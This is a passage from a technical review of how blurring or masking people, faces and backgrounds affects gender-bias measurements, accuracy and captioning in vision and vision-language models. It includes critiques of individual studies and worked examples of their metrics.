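Even weakly blurring the background shifted the bias scores by up to 175% in generative models and 43% in CLIP models. Stronger blur raised these maximums to 203% and 51%. Blacking out 10% of the objects had a smaller effect, at most 49% in generative models and 22% in CLIP models.

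These percentages are relative changes. If $M$ is the original score and $M'$ the score on the altered pictures, then

$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|$$

The table shows what this does to the results for weak background blur on COCO-gender, with YGap in percentage points.

| Model | Original YGap | After blurring | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
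| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| EAGLE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.80 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 9% |

For LLaVA-OneVision, the gap in favour of women grew by 1.88 points from an original 1.13, a relative change of 166%. EAGLE and Qwen2-VL changed by almost the same amount, but EAGLE's relative change is more than four times as large because its original gap was smaller. As $M$ approaches zero, even a small change becomes a very large percentage. Hirota and colleagues therefore left out cases where the original gap was under half a point, which removes the most extreme percentages but still allows a gap of 0.57, just above the limit.

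The percentages for the CLIP models are harder to reproduce. The reported 43% increase is for the smallest model on PHASE, but that model's average MaxSkew rose from 0.180 to 0.250, an increase of only 38%. Perhaps the researchers calculated the relative change for each random sample of pictures and then averaged those changes.

Small gaps also weaken the finding that alterations reorder the models. On FACET, object masking moved Qwen2-VL from one of the least biased models to the second most biased, but its original gap of 0.65 points was close to two other models' gaps of 0.68 and 0.72. mPLUG-Owl3's gap on the same photographs is a more convincing sign of instability. It was 0.72 points in favour of women originally, 0.26 with weak blur, 0.77 with medium blur and 1.10 with strong blur, so a test using only weak blur would have suggested that blurring makes this model fairer.

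### The hidden object or the black patch?

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure responses to objects and backgrounds more than gender bias. By their reading, if the score changes when they black out a handbag, the model had been relying on the handbag. The flatworm example suggests that the model may instead have reacted to the black patch.

One of Jain and colleagues' experiments shows how serious this ambiguity can be. They ranked image squares by importance to a ResNet-50, to a separately trained copy of it, and to a vision transformer, and added a random ranking. When they blacked out the top squares in each ranking, the ResNet-50's answers changed at about the same rate every time, so the effect of the black squares hid any effect of what they covered. When they tested a ViT-S by deleting tokens instead, its own ranking changed its answers fastest, as it should.

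The lighting comparison is the nearest thing the gender study has to a control. Lighting barely predicts gender in three of the four collections, and changing it moved most scores by less than 10%. On PHASE, where lighting does predict gender, the strongest change moved one CLIP model's score by 13%. This fits the idea that a cue's link with gender determines how much the score moves, and it shows that not every edit changes the scores sharply. But the researchers changed brightness by at most 30 steps on a scale of 256, which leaves every object visible and adds no hard edges. The comparison therefore can't show how a model would react to a black rectangle over a patch of empty wall.

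The cues that predicted gender best also tended to produce the largest shifts, with a correlation of 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for CLIP models. But objects and backgrounds, which were stronger cues than lighting, also received the most destructive edits, so the damage to the image may explain some of this correlation.

In the human check, people who looked at heavily altered photographs still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time, so the edits had not hidden the person's gender. This does not show how a trained model reacts to the edits, since a person would also have recognised the half-covered flatworm.

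The relative measure discards the direction of the changes, which is informative. Blacking out objects lowered the average MaxSkew in 59 of 60 combinations of CLIP model, collection and strength, while blurring the background raised it in 59 of 60. The drop could mean that objects had been contributing to stereotyped results, or that black patches make matching less precise, which would bring the results closer to an even split. The rise is harder to reconcile with the claim that backgrounds inflate measured bias, since blurring them should then have lowered it. Blurring the background while the person stays sharp may make the person's gender count for more in the matching.

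A control for the black patch would be simple to add. For every object they hide, researchers could hide an area of the same size and shape that contains no object, and subtract the second effect from the first. Some newer studies do something similar:

- *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) looked for the internal signals that change when an editing program removes writing from a photograph. As a control, the researchers edited boxes of matching number, size and shape in places without writing. The signals they found this way had almost no effect on the model's reading, at 0.1 percentage points.
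- *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masked an eighth of each image. Hiding the regions most relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than hiding random regions for every model and dataset except one, a ResNet on pictures of skin lesions.
- Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, kept only X-rays where editing out the finding reversed the model's answer and editing the rest of the image did not.

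These studies suggest that losing the hidden content usually affects models more than the edit itself does, at least for reading text and for tasks with a clear region of interest. None of them measures gender bias, where effects are often a point or two, so a small reaction to the patch could account for much of the change.

Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity with race in *GeoBiaset*. They used an image generator to insert people of seven perceived races into 329 photographs of places, then asked seven systems where each photograph was taken. Inserting a person whose perceived race didn't match the region lowered continent-level accuracy by 16% to 47%. An inserted person also hides part of the scene, but a masking experiment showed that the hidden area and accidental changes to the background did not fully explain the drop. Blurring the inserted faces showed that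 the effect was not limited to facial appearance, so a face blur would leave some of this racial bias in place.

### Reporting a bias score with its stability

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection of photographs free of such cues. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average relative change under alterations. In their example, a model with a YGap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a YGap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest a combined score,

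$$\beta=\text{Bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much instability counts. With $\Delta$ written as a fraction and $\alpha=1$, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the formula prefers the model they consider less reliable. It agrees with them only when $\alpha$ is above 2.

The combined score does have one clear advantage. Since $\Delta$ is the change divided by the original bias, multiplying by the bias cancels the division:

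$$\beta=|M|+\alpha|M-M'|$$

This is the size of the bias plus a penalty for the absolute change, so small original scores no longer distort it. Publishing $M$ and $M'$ would also avoid that distortion, and would show the direction. Neither version separates a model's reliance on an object from its reaction to the mask covering that object, so the recommendation would be stronger with matched control patches.

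### When the answer doesn't change

Hirota and colleagues tested generative models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and note that larger ones may react differently. Research on newer models has found that they often answer as if nothing in the image were covered, which is almost the opposite of the flatworm problem, where a model reacts to the cover.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. Across six models and three sets of questions, the change was negligible in 40% to 97% of cases. For Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the region had a negligible effect about as often as covering it with a patch (41.5% and 42.0% of cases). Blurring the whole image had a negligible effect in only 6% of cases, so the model was using the picture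 in some way.

The edit did affect the models' internal processing. On 83 of the insensitive cases, a simple classifier given the output of a model's image-processing part could tell blurred pictures from intact ones 72% to 79% of the time. Yet the models' preferred next word changed in only 2% to 11% of those cases. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was no more sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

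For someone covering people to reduce bias, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. It could mean that the model never used the person's appearance, which would be good news. It could also mean that the model fills the gap with what it expects, and then covering the person leaves the stereotype untouched. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that many answers survived blur so strong that no outlines remained, and that models did not reliably report that the image was unreadable. Some even invent the missing content, as GPT-5.2 did for 96% of unreadable chart labels in a test by Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*

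Models can favor one gender even when an image doesn't show it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models on generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, without using black covers. When asked to describe the scene, three of the models almost always wrote "person". When asked to guess the gender, all four called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

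## Large training sets with blurred faces

The main evidence that blurring does little harm comes from privacy research. Several teams have blurred the faces in a large dataset, trained ordinary networks on it and found that accuracy hardly changed. They aimed to protect people's identities, so most of them never measured gender or race, but their results bear on how much accuracy is lost and whether networks come to depend on the blur.

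### ImageNet with its faces hidden

The standard version of ImageNet sorts about 1.4 million photographs into 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. People also appear throughout the other categories, for example walking dogs or drinking beer. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) measured the drawbacks of hiding their faces.

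The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on every picture and paid crowdworkers to correct its boxes, partly because detectors can be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the collection. In 20 categories chosen as difficult, the workers' corrections reduced the average number of missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 pictures.

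Yang and colleagues tried two covers. One was a flat grey overlay in the average colour of the training pictures. The other was a feathered blur, which has no hard edges. They enlarged each face box by a tenth of its diagonal on every side and made a mask $M$ from the boxes. They then blurred both the picture $x$ and the mask itself. Writing $\tilde x$ and $\tilde M$ for the blurred versions, the result is

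$$x'=\tilde M\odot\tilde x+(1-\tilde M)\odot x$$

This is the earlier formula for covers, but with a softened mask. In the middle of a large face, $\tilde M$ is close to 1 and almost only the blurred picture shows. It falls gradually to 0 towards the edge, and a pixel where $\tilde M=0.5$ is an equal mix of blurred and sharp. Softening the mask removes the outline of the box, but a network can still detect a blurred patch in an otherwise sharp photograph.

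The team trained 15 kinds of network, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, three times each. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a network's first answer is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five answers is right.

| Trained on | Tested on | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 70.0 | 89.1 |
| Blurred faces | Blurred faces | 69.4 | 88.6 |
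| Grey faces | Grey faces | 69.1 | 88.4 |
| Blurred faces | Original | 69.1 | 88.4 |

On average, blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by about 0.7 points and the overlay lowered it by about 0.9. These averages include the 83% of pictures without faces, which neither method changed.

### Masks, harmonicas and huskies

Accuracy fell more in categories where faces took up more of the picture. In categories with less than 1% of the image area blurred, top-5 accuracy fell by 0.30 points, compared with 4.04 points where the blur covered 8% or more. The drop was largest for objects that people hold against their faces, because the blur covered the objects too. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.93 points for harmonicas and 8.71 for masks.

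Blurring faces lowered top-1 accuracy for "Eskimo dog" from 50.8% to 38.0% and raised it for "Siberian husky" from 46.3% to 63.2%, although most pictures of either breed contain no human face. Yang and colleagues found that training on blurred pictures instead of the originals tended to change the label the networks ranked first from "Eskimo dog" to "Siberian husky". The same happened with other near-synonyms, such as "projectile" and "missile". Top-5 accuracy barely changed for the dogs, so the networks still recognised them and differed only in which label they ranked first.

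That explains how the scores could change so much, but not why the preference changed. A blurred face could decide such a close choice if people appear slightly more often with one breed than the other, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Could a blur give away the category?

Faces appear in 97.5% of the bridegroom pictures and 0.1% of those of rock beauty, a saltwater fish. If a network had to choose between only those two labels, with equally many pictures of each, a blurred patch would point to the bridegroom 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 labels to choose from, one patch is a much weaker clue. If every category had the same number of pictures, the chance that a picture with a blurred face showed a bridegroom would be

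$$\frac{0.975}{1000\times0.17}\approx0.6\%$$

compared with 0.1% before looking. The blur would still help to rule out fish and birds. A sharp face carries the same clue, so the blur adds no information about the category, though it might make the clue easier to learn.

The main results don't rule out that the networks used blurred patches as a cue, because the test pictures were blurred too and the cue would have helped. Yang and colleagues report better evidence in an appendix, where they took networks trained on blurred faces and tested them on the original pictures. All 15 kinds of network did slightly worse than on the blurred pictures, by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. The whole difference must come from pictures with faces, since the others are identical in both tests. If faces are as common in the test pictures as in the whole collection, accuracy on pictures with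 faces was about 1.5 points lower.

The loss of accuracy could mean that the networks had been using the blur, since a sharp face contains more information than a blurred one, but it could also mean that they were merely unused to sharp faces. The average effect is small, but an average over 1,000 categories could hide a large effect on one of them, such as bridegrooms. A direct test would be to blur a face-sized patch of empty water in the fish pictures and see whether the predictions shift towards categories whose pictures often include people. Yang and colleagues didn't try this, and they reported only overall accuracy for the crossed tests.

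They also ran the opposite test, giving blurred pictures to 24 networks trained on the originals. Top-5 accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.9%. With bright red, green or blue patches over the faces, it fell to between 89.2% and 89.4%. These effects are far milder than in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, where scattered black squares led to the answer "crossword", presumably because most of the pictures here had no patch and most of the others had a small one.

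### Training for other tasks

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then on a smaller dataset for a different purpose. Yang and colleagues checked whether hiding faces in the first stage harmed performance in the second. For small pictures of objects and for photographs of scenes, the differences were mostly within a point. For finding objects in photographs, mean average precision was 79.40 when the first stage used original faces, 79.29 with blurred faces and 79.39 with grey ones. Even the scores for finding people did not fall.

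The fourth task was to label the attributes of the celebrity faces in CelebA, and the results varied a great deal. Blurring in the first stage lowered AlexNet's score from 55.5 to 50.7 and raised ResNet-50's from 42.8 to 50.9. ResNet-50 had done worse after training on original ImageNet pictures than with no first stage, so its apparent gain is weak evidence about blurring. Overall, networks trained on blurred faces were competitive. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn general features in the first stage and faces in the second. If so, blurring a general training set would do little to stop a network from later learning gender from any dataset in which people are visible.

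### Blurred and swapped faces in COCO

He, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection*, did measure gender. They trained Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them, on several versions of COCO. In one version, they blurred an oval inside each face found by the detector MTCNN and randomly shifted the oval's brightness to scramble skin tone.

In other versions, the researchers swapped the faces. They picked a reference face from a labelled collection, which let them decide the mix of genders and races in advance, and rotated and scaled it to line up with the original. An image generator then combined the original's expression with the reference's skin, hair colour and apparent gender, and they cut out the new face and pasted it into the photograph. Swapping breaks the link between the face and the scene, so that a face in a kitchen is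 no more likely to look female than one on a sports field, but it doesn't remove gender or race from the picture.

Average precision over all objects was 37.9 with original faces, 37.8 with blurred ones and 38.0 with faces balanced by gender and race. Deleting the pictures in which MTCNN found a face lowered it to 36.5, so altering faces was better than discarding photographs. The scores for finding people are more informative about the cover:

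| Trained on | Tested on original | Tested on blurred | Tested on swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Blurred | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| Swapped, balanced | 52.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 |

Each network trained on altered faces beat the ordinary one on pictures altered in the same way. He and colleagues suggest that the networks had picked up artefacts around the modified faces. But relying on these artefacts should have lowered their scores on original photographs, which have none, and those scores didn't drop. The table fits a milder explanation, that training on altered faces stops those faces from distracting the network.

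There was also little need to rely on the artefacts. About 64,000 of the training pictures contained people, but MTCNN found faces in fewer than 32,000, which left many people unblurred. The blur was weak, averaging over a window only a sixth as tall as the face, which would probably leave the eyes and mouth as dark smudges.

To test how well gender could be predicted from each network's internal features, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on those features to tell men from women. On one collection of photographs, the classifier was right 85.4% of the time with the network trained on original faces and 85.7% with the one trained on blurred faces. On video frames, the figures were 80.6% and 80.3%. He and colleagues conclude that hiding gender would probably also require changing hair and bodies.

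That is likely, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The classifier received photographs of people with their faces showing, so it measured what the network could detect about a visible person, not what information remained in the covered pictures. All the networks had also started from ordinary ImageNet training, which includes half a million faces, so they could have learned the features that separate men from women then. Because of that earlier training, He and colleagues also overstate their detection result when they describe a detector that has never seen a real face.

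They also looked for stereotyped associations, such as men with science, using a test adapted from psychology. The test showed only minor differences between versions. It also showed highly significant biases in a network with random weights, which casts doubt on the test.

### When the task is to find the people

Blurring looks more harmful in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, where Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) compared three ways to cover faces and whole bodies: a blur, a flat grey fill, and a realistic replacement. The replacements came from DeepPrivacy2, a program that deletes the face or person and generates a new one in the gap. They trained models on covered pictures and always tested them on intact ones. Cityscapes is a set of street scenes taken from cars. The keypoint task is to locate joints and facial points.

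| Cover in training | Cityscapes: people | COCO: boxes around people | COCO: keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 55.7 | 65.2 |
| Face blurred | 34.9 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Face grey | 34.9 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Face replaced | 35.0 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Body blurred | 2.1 | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| Body grey | 0.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| Body replaced | 20.3 | 24.0 | 15.6 |

Covering faces made no difference in the street scenes, where most people are tiny and a detector found a face on only a quarter of them. On COCO the detector found faces on 64% of people, and covering them lowered the keypoint score by 11.7 to 13.2 points. Covering a face hides keypoints such as the nose, which might explain that drop, but the boxes around people also got worse. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the network had probably learned that blurred or grey patches appear on human bodies, and so missed people without them.

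This would be a mask cue of the kind Lee and colleagues warned about, and the results for whole bodies make it plausible. When every labelled person in the street scenes was a grey shape, the trained network found almost no real pedestrians, most likely because it had learned to detect grey shapes. But the network had also never seen a face or a coat, and that missing information could lower its score even if it didn't rely on the grey shapes. Networks trained with realistic replacements scored better, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because the replacements remove the grey shapes and also restore some of the missing information. Testing the same networks on covered pictures would have separated them. If the networks found grey silhouettes easily but hardly any real people, the cover would clearly be the cue.

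The large loss on COCO also conflicts with the results of He and colleagues, who found no loss on the same dataset. Hukkelås and Lindseth used a different face detector and blurred every face over the same distance, which blurs small faces much more strongly. Their networks probably had fewer intact faces to learn from, but neither study varied these settings to test whether they explain the difference.

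Methods for replacing people with generated ones have since improved. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that training on DeepPrivacy2's bodies made people detection less precise, while training on bodies from a newer kind of generator did not. Dinh and Jin (2026), in *Unsafe2Safe*, use a language model to write editing instructions for each private picture, and report accuracy close to that from training on the originals. But the generated people still have an apparent gender and race, so these methods can only shuffle those attributes, as face swapping does.

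### Billions of pictures

The largest experiment is *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's research lab FAIR. It compared four ways of covering faces: the feathered blur, a black box, pixelization, and a four-by-four grid of blocks with random noise. Pixelization divides a face into blocks and gives each its average colour. The experiment used a single block, so each face became a patch of one colour.

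They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP, on 2.1 billion image-text pairs. They then tested MetaCLIP on intact pictures from datasets it had not been trained to label. They also trained networks on COCO to outline objects and to match a person's pixels to points on a body.

| Cover | ImageNet | MetaCLIP on ImageNet | MetaCLIP on traffic signs | Outlining objects | Body pose |
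|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.85 | 64.83 | 35.52 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Feathered blur | 74.98 | 64.35 | 38.98 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| One colour | 75.36 | 64.83 | 35.50 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| Coarse blocks with noise | 75.33 | 64.67 | 37.30 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.09 | 64.38 | 32.94 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

Every loss on ImageNet is under a point. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe blur as the cover that preserves the most accuracy, but in these results it did best only on body pose and traffic signs. On ImageNet it did worst of the four covers, although it leaves the most detail. Faces have no obvious bearing on traffic signs, yet blurring faces raised the traffic sign score by 3.46 points and blacking them out lowered it by 2.58, which gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Gaps of half a point between covers therefore mean little.

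Scores fell most on body pose, as they had for Hukkelås and Lindseth, but by only 1.8 to 2.5 points. The black box did slightly worse than the other methods on this task. Across these results, covering faces lowers performance little unless the task concerns people, and the size of the drop on those tasks varies widely.

*DataComp* (2023) made the same feathered blur a default setting for a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. In its tests, blurring reduced ImageNet accuracy from 20.9% to 19.6% with one data selection method and from 28.7% to 28.2% with another. It warns that the blur may do more harm to models that generate faces. The blur depends on an automatic detector that misses some faces, so the training data still includes many sharp ones. An audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), estimates that the detector misses faces in at least 100 million of the images.

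### What a blur leaves behind

Mahloujifar and colleagues also showed that the standard blur can often be undone. An exact Gaussian blur loses no information, because each blurred picture comes from only one original, and even the rounded versions in common software keep much of it. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until blurring it produced the blurred picture. To avoid exposing real people, they measured success on digits instead of faces. A program read 57% of blurred house-number digits correctly, and 84% after the blur was reversed. Trying to reverse single-colour patches did not improve accuracy.

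Another of their tests is closer to an audit for gender. They trained a new classifier on blurred house-number digits, without trying to reverse the blur, and it identified 84% of them correctly. When each digit was reduced to a single colour, accuracy was 20%. They point out that information is hard to hide when there are only a few possibilities. A face can belong to any of millions of people, but the gender labels in this research have only two values. A blur could therefore prevent a stranger from identifying the person and still leave enough information to tell a man from a woman.

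Single-colour patches are better for privacy, but a patch filled with a face's average colour can still reveal race. That average is roughly the person's skin tone, so the patch removes everything about the face except that cue. Using the same grey or black patch for everyone would remove it too.

### Why accuracy and gender both survive

A small loss of accuracy shows that the task made little use of faces. A network can identify a barber's chair or a beer bottle without seeing who is using it. Whether gender is still predictable depends on what the rest of the picture contains. The audit by Meister and colleagues showed that blacking out faces in COCO hardly affects how well a classifier can predict gender. Some information about identity survives too. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had a surprisingly small effect on systems that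 match pictures of the same person. These privacy results show that blurring faces reduces accuracy only slightly, but they give no reason to think it reduces bias.

Covering more of the person would remove more gender cues, and for some tasks it does little harm to accuracy. When Hukkelås and Lindseth retrained their street-scene network without the "person" label, covering whole bodies did not affect how well it found cars, buses or trucks. The network did worse on bicycles and their riders, probably because these overlapped with covered people. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a 2024 study of COCO by a different Lee and colleagues, where covering people caused larger losses for objects that often appear with them. This is a problem for anyone covering people to reduce bias, because an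 object can become linked with one gender only if it often appears with people. Covering is therefore most likely to worsen results for the objects that most need correcting, such as handbags and skateboards.

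## Captioning and question answering when people are covered

A classifier that lists objects can label a bench and a handbag and omit the person. A captioning model, which writes a sentence about an image, usually has to mention the person because the human-written captions it was trained on do. When the person is covered, the model still has to produce a word for them.

### A covered snowboarder

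Suppose a black silhouette hides someone riding a snowboard. The slope and the board remain visible. The model writes its caption one word at a time, and each word depends on the picture $x$ and on the words before it. Training minimises

$$L_{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_t\log p(w_t\mid w_{0:t-1},x)$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ in the human caption and $N$ is the number of pictures in a batch. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the words that people wrote.

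Suppose people who captioned snowboarding pictures wrote "man" 50% of the time, "person" 40% and "woman" 10%. A model that has learned these shares perfectly and always picks the most likely word after "a" will write "a man riding a snowboard" for every covered snowboarder. The caption is fluent and fits everything visible, so a reader can't tell that the model chose "man" based on the snow.

A captioning model's guess at a person's gender can also affect the words that follow. In the master's thesis *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) counted 2,658 uses of "a man in a" in COCO's training captions, 433 of them followed by "suit". A model trained on COCO wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for three pictures that showed neither.

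People who write captions also guess gender. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) noted in *Women Also Snowboard* that annotators may call a snowboarder "man" even when nothing visible shows the person's gender. In one COCO picture of a distant snowboarder with an obscured face, Bhargava found that two captions used "woman", one "man", one "guy" and one "snowboarder". By her counts, 615 training pictures that show only one person have captions that disagree about gender. When one caption disagreed with the other four, it called an apparent woman male in 77 pictures and an apparent man female in 47, although COCO has far more pictures of men. A model trained on these captions learns that it can choose a gendered word based on the scene.

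### Covering people only during training

Hendricks and colleagues built a captioning model called Equalizer. It learns from two versions of each training photograph, the original and a copy in which the picture's average colour replaces everything inside the person's outline. After training, it captions only uncovered photographs.

The Appearance Confusion Loss applies to the covered copy $x'$. Let $G_w$ be the set of words for women and $G_m$ the set for men, in practice just "woman" and "man". The loss measures how far the model leans towards one of them:

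$$C(x')=\Big|\sum_{g\in G_w}p(g\mid w_{0:t-1},x')-\sum_{g\in G_m}p(g\mid w_{0:t-1},x')\Big|$$

$$L_{AC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_t\mathbb{1}[w_t\in G_w\cup G_m]\;C(x')$$

This loss applies only at positions where the human caption has a gendered word. The ordinary caption loss applies at all other positions, so the model still has to learn to mention the snowboard.

For the covered snowboarder, $C$ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The loss is zero whenever "man" and "woman" are equally likely, so it doesn't directly reward the word "person". But if training brings those two probabilities to 30% each and leaves "person" at 40%, "person" becomes the most likely word.

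The Confident Loss applies to the uncovered photograph:

$$L_{Con}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_t\big(\mathbb{1}[w_t\in G_w]\,F^W(x)+\mathbb{1}[w_t\in G_m]\,F^M(x)\big)$$

$$F^W(x)=\frac{\sum_{g\in G_m}p(g\mid w_{0:t-1},x)}{\sum_{g\in G_w}p(g\mid w_{0:t-1},x)+\epsilon}$$

$F^M$ swaps the two sets, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a picture shows a woman and the model gives "woman" 50%, "man" 20% and "person" 30%, the value is 0.4. Because the formula compares only the gendered words, the model can keep "person" fairly likely without a penalty. The full objective is

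$$L=L_{CE}+10\,L_{AC}+L_{Con}$$

Hendricks and colleagues added these losses to Show and Tell, an existing captioning network, and tested the resulting model on two sets of COCO pictures. MSCOCO-Bias has about three pictures of men for each picture of a woman, and MSCOCO-Balanced has 500 of each. The error rate is the percentage of captions that name the wrong gender, so neutral captions don't count as errors.

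| Training | Error, MSCOCO-Bias | Error, MSCOCO-Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.83 | 19.30 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 12.85 | 18.30 |
| Tenfold weight on gendered words | 13.56 | 16.30 |
| Confusion loss only | 12.38 | 17.40 |
| Confident loss only | 7.57 | 10.10 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 7.02 | 8.10 |

Equalizer made far fewer mistakes, but most of the improvement came from the Confident Loss, which uses no covered pictures. Adding the covered copies to the Confident Loss lowered the error by about half a point on the first set and two points on the second, though using the copies alone had little effect.

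Equalizer made fewer errors partly because it used fewer gendered words. On MSCOCO-Bias, the share of captions with the right gender for pictures of men fell from 75% with ordinary training to 59% with Equalizer, because more captions were neutral. For pictures of women, captions with the wrong gender fell from 34% to 13%, and those with the right one rose from 46% to 57%. Among captions that gave a gender, the share that were wrong fell from 42% to 18% for women and rose from 5% to 7% for men. So Equalizer was better at recognising women and slightly worse at recognising men. Its captions also matched human ones slightly less well, scoring 24.3 instead of 25.2 on METEOR, a standard measure of overlap.

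### What this use of a mask avoids

Equalizer receives intact photographs in use, so no black shape can confuse it or hide the pan or snowboard it has to describe. Its training also discourages it from relying on a person's silhouette. Meister and colleagues showed that a silhouette alone often reveals gender, and a network trained in the usual way on covered pictures can use this cue. Equalizer's confusion loss penalises any preference for "man" or "woman" on a covered copy, whether it comes from the outline or the scene.

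The cover itself could still become a cue. A model can satisfy the confusion loss by recognising the flat patch and giving male and female words equal probability only when it finds one. On intact photographs, it would then rely on the scene as before. The small effect of the confusion loss used alone fits this explanation, though Hendricks and colleagues didn't test it. One test would be to put the same patch over empty snow beside a fully visible snowboarder. If the caption changed from "woman" to "person", the patch would be the trigger.

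Background cues also limit the method. The scene helps predict what annotators wrote, so the ordinary caption loss still trains the model to use it on intact photographs. The confusion loss opposes this only on the covered copies. Hendricks and colleagues checked which point in each picture most influenced the gendered word. With one kind of heat map, that point fell on the person in 47.5% of cases for Equalizer, 37.0% for ordinary training and 21.0% for random points. Blacking out one square of the picture at a time gave 53.7%, 42.8% and 21.3%, though this test is susceptible to the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues described. Equalizer's strongest evidence therefore still lay outside the person in about half of the pictures.

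Of the human captions that mentioned both a person and a motorcycle, 40% used a word for a man. The share rose to 81% in captions from a model trained the ordinary way, and Equalizer reduced it only to 65%.

Other researchers tried to make a model use the person in the image without covering anyone. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) rearranged COCO so that the usual pairings of gender and scene differed between training and test pictures. Most captioning models then made many gender errors, especially for women. A model trained to base its gendered words on the right part of the image made significantly fewer of these errors, and the quality of its captions was still competitive.

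### Describing the scene first and naming gender afterwards

Bhargava split the work between two models. The first writes gender-neutral captions. She trained it on intact COCO photographs after replacing "man" and "woman" with "person", "boy" and "girl" with "youngster", and "his" and "her" with "its" in the captions. The second, a ResNet-50, receives only the person, cut out of the photograph, and classifies them as "male", "female" or "indeterminate". A program then puts that label into the neutral caption. This is the reverse of covering people, because the scene is removed from the gender classifier's input instead of the person.

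Removing gender from the text had almost no effect on caption quality. Bhargava compared the neutral model with an ordinary one whose captions she neutralised afterwards. On CIDEr, another measure of agreement with human captions, the neutral model scored 0.915 and the ordinary one 0.910. She also collected test pictures that go against the training data's stereotypes, such as women with snowboards and men knitting. On these, the neutral model scored 0.913 for pictures of women, compared with 0.853 for the ordinary model, and 0.862 for pictures of men, compared with 0.733. Neither model's captions contained gendered words when they were scored, so the gain must come from the rest of the sentence. This suggests that a wrong or stereotyped first word had made the description of the activity worse. The set is small, with 113 pictures of women and 69 of men, and Bhargava found that such scores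 sometimes favour the less meaningful caption.

The second model was better at recognising women:

| Accuracy (%) | Male | Female | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning model, whole picture | 85.5 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Classifier, person's box | 85.6 | 83.3 | 47.3 |
| Classifier, person's outline | 86.0 | 81.0 | 42.9 |

The last column matters most for a covered or distant snowboarder, and neither classifier did well there. The classifier that used the box assigned a gender to 70 of 133 people whom nearly all annotators had described neutrally. Bhargava suggests that it had too few examples to learn from and that some labels were wrong, since an annotator may choose to write "person" even when the gender is obvious. Her results also depend on hand-drawn boxes and outlines.

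With gender put back in, the combined system scored 0.893 on the whole test set, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.902, but it did better on the stereotype-breaking pictures for both women and men. Stereotyped guesses raise scores on the whole test set because the annotators made them too.

### What current models do with a hidden region

Vision-language models have replaced these captioning networks, and several studies in 2026 tested what they write when part of a picture is missing. In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared blurring with masking as ways to protect people who upload photographs to online services. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model anyone can download. They edited 736 photographs of 11 landmarks in two ways, blurring sensitive objects in one version and covering each object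 with a placeholder in the other. The models answered eight questions about every version, including questions about the person's job, marital status and probable gender.

Answers about blurred pictures were on average 75% similar in meaning to the original answers, and answers about masked pictures were 74% similar. The share of answers in the lowest band for personal information was 90% with blurring and 86% with masking. Chaudhari and colleagues write that masking gives stronger privacy, but the 90% and 86% figures don't support that. High shares are partly to be expected, because some of the photographs held no clear personal information to begin with.

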